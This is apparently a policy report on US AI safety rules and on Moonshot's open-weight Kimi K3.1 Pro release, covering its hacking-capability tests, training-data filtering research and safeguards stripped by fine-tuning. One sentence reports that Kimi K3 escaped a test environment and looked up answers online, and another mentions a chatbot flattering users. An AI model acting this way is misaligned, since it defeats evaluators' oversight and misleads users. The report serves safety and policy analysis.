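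The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that by 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies have a January date for board reviews.

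Faisal notes that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Missing one might bring bad publicity and strengthen the case for a binding rule. The White House was considering such a rule when the companies signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit could be sued for deceiving them, with or without the accord.

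Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the Senate about earlier voluntary commitments. They argued that such commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory standards and independent audits. In the polls described earlier, most voters also preferred required review to voluntary review.

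The accord has the advantage of speed, since its first deadline falls three months after the signing. Its effect will depend on what the auditors look for. An auditor who only checked whether OpenAI had followed its release process in April 2025 would have missed the flattery, while one free to design new tests might have found it. But each company hires its own auditor and might prefer a less thorough one.

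### Government approval without a law

The federal government already influences releases in ways the accord does not mention. OpenAI said it was starting GPT-5.6 with a preview for a small group of partners at the government's request, according to an announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Axios reported on 8 July 2026 that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

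OpenAI had no general legal duty to wait for that approval. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says that safety vetting is formally voluntary, but in practice the White House controls releases through executive orders and export control directives. The suspension in June of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models shows that the White House can also act against models people already use.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the government had still not published its framework for approving models and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding test or its developer negotiated well. Users also cannot tell which faults would lead the government to act after a model's release.

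### The three proposals in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who tests the models and in what happens if the regulator does nothing.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes three groups of developers in that version. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Large developers would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. The largest,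 roughly five companies, would have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess them continuously.

The July bill would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, even if only the developer's own staff were using it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. It would also have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects. Trahan's revised version drops the limit on state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

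The federal fines would be much larger than those in the states. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives a limit of $1 million per violation per day in the July version. A 90-day violation could therefore bring a fine of $90 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

Private verifiers could bring expertise that the government lacks, but they would depend on developers for business. Licensing partly addresses this conflict of interest, because the regulator could remove a verifier that was too lenient. An earlier draft would have weakened another safeguard by shielding verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

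Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December 2026, is the only one of the three bills that would require government approval before every release of an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations for verification. Hashim and colleagues describe it as putting the administration's informal approval system into law. Developers would probably benefit from clearer rules, but they could no longer release a model without permission.

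The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If the regulator was slow to decide, MONITOR would keep a model off the market, whereas SAFE would probably let a model that appeared to meet the standards go ahead unless someone stopped it.

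SAFE also stands out because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the final text makes this liability strict, a company whose computers were broken into by another company's agent during a task, for example, would not have to show that the developer had been careless. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities.

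The sponsors of SAFE, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. This power would take effect almost at once, but most of the act would take 18 months to do so, according to Hashim and colleagues, which is longer than OpenAI took to get from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2.

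Government testing would also need far more money. Third Way puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing body for testing models, at $15 million. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year, including equipment and support, that budget would pay for 50 evaluators.

None of the proposals is likely to become law quickly. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

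| Instrument | Trigger | Tester | Access to the model | Power after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | New or substantially modified model; critical safety incident | The developer | No outside access required | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | New or substantially modified model; critical safety incident | The developer | No outside access required | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
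| White House Accord (voluntary) | Agreed deadlines | Internal team and hired auditor | Whatever the company allows | None |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | New or substantially modified model; critical safety incident | Private verifiers | Continuous assessment of the largest developers | Government can block a model; daily fines |
| MONITOR Act (proposal) | Any release of an advanced model | Private verifiers | Review before approval | Government can block a model |
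| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal use or public release | Government evaluators | Inside the company | Emergency order to halt a model; civil penalties; liability |

### A fault found after three months

Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion releases a hosted chatbot in January 2027, built on a model powerful enough to fall under both state laws. By April it has 100 million users. A hospital pharmacist then notices that the chatbot sometimes recommends ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. If it has given this advice to one user in 20,000, 5,000 people have received it.

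The company would not have to tell California about the advice. The advice could seriously injure more than 50 people, but it is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 because it involves no weapon, no crime by the model and no loss of control. New York's amended definitions are similar, so the answer there is probably the same. The pharmacist could contact either state, but neither could use its AI law to test the chatbot or order a correction.

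Under the accord, the company's auditor could investigate the problem, but only the company could decide how to respond. It could change the system prompt within hours. If it refused, a state attorney general could sue under consumer protection law, as eight states did over ChatGPT in October 2026, and ask a court to order a change. A lawsuit would probably take far longer than changing the prompt.

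The proposals in Congress might not help much either. FRONTIER's reporting rules concern critical safety incidents and catastrophic risks, and a dosing error is probably neither. SAFE's evaluators could find the fault if the government's standards covered medical advice. SAFE's liability rule might not cover a patient who took the wrong dose, because the patient was the user, not a third party.

Suppose the pharmacist has instead found a wording that gets the chatbot to explain in expert detail how to make a nerve agent. This could be a catastrophic risk under California's law, but the company still has no incident to report, because nobody has been hurt. If the company's published framework commits it to fixing such faults and it does nothing, the attorney general can seek a fine, but the state still cannot make the company switch the chatbot off.

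The federal proposals would make more difference here. The July version of FRONTIER would have required a large developer to report the risk even if it had not yet caused harm. The Commerce Secretary could then have suspended or restricted the chatbot. SAFE would provide a similar emergency power, and its evaluators, who would already be inside the company, could check whether a repair worked. In the EU, the Commission can already demand access to a model and restrict it.

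MONITOR's approval process could have missed the fault in January, since the verifiers might not have tried wording that exposed it. Its value in April would depend on how quickly the government could reopen its decision. An approval that the government rarely reviewed could even make matters worse if users took it as proof that the chatbot was safe.

If someone used the instructions to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, the company would have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if more people were in imminent danger.

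A federal order to suspend the chatbot would cut off all 100 million users, almost none of whom had asked about nerve agents. A narrower order could require the company to block the subject, but the government would have to test the block itself, as the Grok case showed. A separate bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The company in this example can already do all three because it hosts the model.

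## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer shut the model down, because other people can run their own copies. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, gave up that control in November 2026 when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models so far. Before the release, Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking, and it published figures on how well this worked.

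### What Moonshot released and tested

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October in its own apps and as a paid service for programmers. It promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November, and did so that day. For the twelve days before the weights were published, K3.1 Pro was a hosted model that Moonshot could still have changed or withdrawn. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

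K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July. Most of the extra training rewarded the model for completing tasks in hundreds of fields. It scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

The model also became steadily better at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and to security tasks among the exercises. For the open release, the company removed both and kept its general programming data.

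Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Node.js and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results, including those for a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the removal.

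| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This principle lets open models get better at hacking without limit, as long as closed models do so first. It also considers only capability, although the provider of a closed model can refuse requests and ban users. A slightly less capable open model may therefore be more useful to a criminal.

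Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), a government body, published its own tests on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*. It had models attack simulated company networks. The institute found K3.1 Pro about as capable as Mythos 5, a June 2026 model to which Anthropic restricts access, and called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level. K3.1 Pro is therefore probably better at these longer tasks than any model the public could download before, even though DeepSeek's model had scored higher on Moonshot's test.

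Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That is far too few attempts to rank the models. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 nearly completed. Neither broke into the most difficult network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so. Each of K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42.

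Three in ten is much lower than 81% because an attack on a network takes many steps, while Moonshot pointed the model to a single flaw in its test. The simulated networks also had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

### What changes when the weights are public

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. When GPT-4o turned out to flatter users, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering it, people would still have their copies and could share them.

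If the chatbot that recommended ten times the right dose of a blood thinner had run on an open-weight model, the developer could publish a corrected version, and hospitals that installed it would be safer, assuming retraining had removed the fault. Other hospitals would keep using the old version, and the developer couldn't be sure of warning them all because it would have no complete list of them. If the fault were instead that a certain wording made the model give instructions for a nerve agent, a new version would help even less, because anyone who wanted the instructions would keep the old one.

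The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. The provider of a hosted model can notice that thousands of users are getting the same bad advice, or that one of them is planning an attack. Moonshot can do this for customers of its own service but relies on everyone else to report problems. According to Constantin, K3 had already escaped from a test environment in August and looked up the answers online.

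Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and a user who runs the model can leave them out. Others are trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken them. This can happen by accident when a company trains a model on its own harmless documents. Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. K3.1 Pro refused none of the British institute's hacking tasks, so it had little built-in protection against hacking requests to disable.

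### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's refusals because the model still has the underlying knowledge. Developers can try to prevent it from learning that knowledge by filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

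The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, or about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and keep the harmless ones. This took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. A model could have scored 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version that did not show the options together, but they did as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects.

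The team then tried to teach the models the missing biology. Safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps of this kind of fine-tuning, but the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly weakened the safeguard the team used for comparison. Filtering therefore also helps when a company adapts a model with no harmful intent.

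O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many, since someone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They think finding good training material would be harder. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also did not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user or search tool supplied. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack.

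In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about a 30th. Both methods worked better in larger models, which is encouraging, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, over 1,500 times as many as the largest model in the experiment.

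Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions Evo 2, whose training data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. But the results of filtering vary. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to limit broad fields of knowledge better than narrow behaviours.

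### How far filtering went with Kimi

Moonshot's filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement in hacking. Further training raised the share of flaws the model exploited from 33.3% to 81%, and would have raised it to 90.5% without filtering. Filtering therefore doubled the share of flaws the model failed to exploit, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker may need to exploit only one.

One likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding how the program goes wrong. Moonshot kept its general programming data because it wanted a good programming model. Virology papers are easier to leave out, because a model doesn't need them to write working software. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit skills as closely connected as attacking and defending computers.

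Timing may also matter, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data from the start, while Moonshot filtered only the training it added to K3, which could already exploit a third of the flaws. Moonshot's comparison can't separate the two explanations. A developer would have to train a large model from scratch without security material and test how well it hacks. The comparison also doesn't show how easily someone could teach K3.1 Pro the skill it lost, though an attacker would have little reason to try, since the model already exploits 81% of the flaws.

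Maier rightly values the comparison even though the effect was modest, because developers rarely publish results with and without a safeguard. If Moonshot had said only that it had removed hacking data, readers could easily have assumed that the model could no longer hack.

### Where rules can still act

A rule can affect every copy of a model only before its weights are released. China has the most direct power over Moonshot's decisions. In October, it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and limiting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. If the final rules cover downloadable weights, China could stop a release like this one.

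Other governments have less direct power. The EU applies its stricter duties to open-weight models with systemic risk, so a Chinese company that wants European customers has a reason to comply. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned ones. Such pressure may influence the next release, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

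A delay between a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights gives outsiders time to test it. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test from that period. According to TechInformed, K3 did not take full control in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

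The British results for K3.1 Pro came out 34 days after the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so that developers can respond to what they learn. A foreign agency that found a danger during the delay could warn Moonshot and its government, but could not stop the release.

After release, governments can still regulate the websites that distribute the weights and the companies that host the model for others. At one byte per weight, K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 20 advanced AI chips with 141 gigabytes each. Most people will therefore use it through a hosting company, which can monitor requests, install a corrected version for all its customers or drop the model. A government can regulate hosts on its own territory wherever the developer is based. A determined criminal could still use a host abroad or rent the chips and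 run the model privately, and smaller models need far less equipment.

American regulators could also require businesses that build products on the model to test it, add safeguards and correct mistakes, even though Moonshot is in China. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Cursor used an earlier Kimi model to help build its programming agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses another Kimi model for simpler work. Regulating these businesses is probably the best way to deal with ordinary faults such as a wrong dose, because the product has an identifiable seller, but it does nothing about people who use the model in secret.

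Liability has similar limits. Suppose a German company adapts a Chinese model, an Irish company hosts it, and a clinic uses it to advise a patient, who is injured. Casper and colleagues warn that such long supply chains make it harder to establish who is responsible. It would probably be easier for the patient to sue the clinic or one of the European companies than the Chinese developer, and a judgment against a developer with no local property might be impossible to enforce. European companies that expect to pay for such injuries have a reason to test the model before they use it. Victims of hacking often cannot sue anyone because they don't know who attacked them.

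Preparing for misuse is the only measure that requires no cooperation from the developer or users. The AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, which gives defenders some warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. On that estimate, the hacking abilities of the best closed models in December 2026 would become freely available between April and July 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects this to happen in 2027. Software companies could use the time to find and repair flaws, but the repairs protect only customers who install them.

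### The case for open release

Open-weight models are hard to regulate because they cannot be recalled, but this also protects the people who rely on them. When the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June, foreign companies that used them had to find replacements. A company with its own copy of Kimi would not face that problem. It could also keep confidential documents on its own computers and adapt the model to its work.

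Open models also put pressure on the prices of closed ones. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot charged half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points, Claude Opus 5.5 58 and GPT-6 Astra 53. Other companies can also host K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot has to compete with them even for customers who want its own model.

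Outside researchers can study an open-weight model without its developer's permission. They can inspect its internal activity, retrain it and repeat a test years later on the same weights. Much of what researchers know about how fine-tuning corrupts a model, or how filtering protects one, comes from open-weight models. Outsiders test closed models too, but the providers can decide who runs the tests and on what terms.

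Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, especially those who maintain old software that rarely gets a security check. The argument is strongest for organisations that cannot get a restricted model such as Mythos 5. But attackers gain the same abilities, and nobody has measured which side gains more from K3.1 Pro. The AI Security Institute recognises the benefits of open models, but The Decoder reports that it has also warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

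Supporters can also argue that holding back K3.1 Pro would have achieved little, because DeepSeek's open model did better on Moonshot's hacking test. The British results weaken this argument, since K3.1 Pro did better than earlier open models on longer attacks. Any developer could also use the same argument to justify releasing a model slightly behind a rival's. Open models trailed closed ones by six to ten months for most of 2025 and have trailed them by four to seven since July 2026. Even if this gap stops shrinking, the hacking ability available to anyone will keep rising as closed models improve, and a hospital with outdated software will face a greater threat each year.
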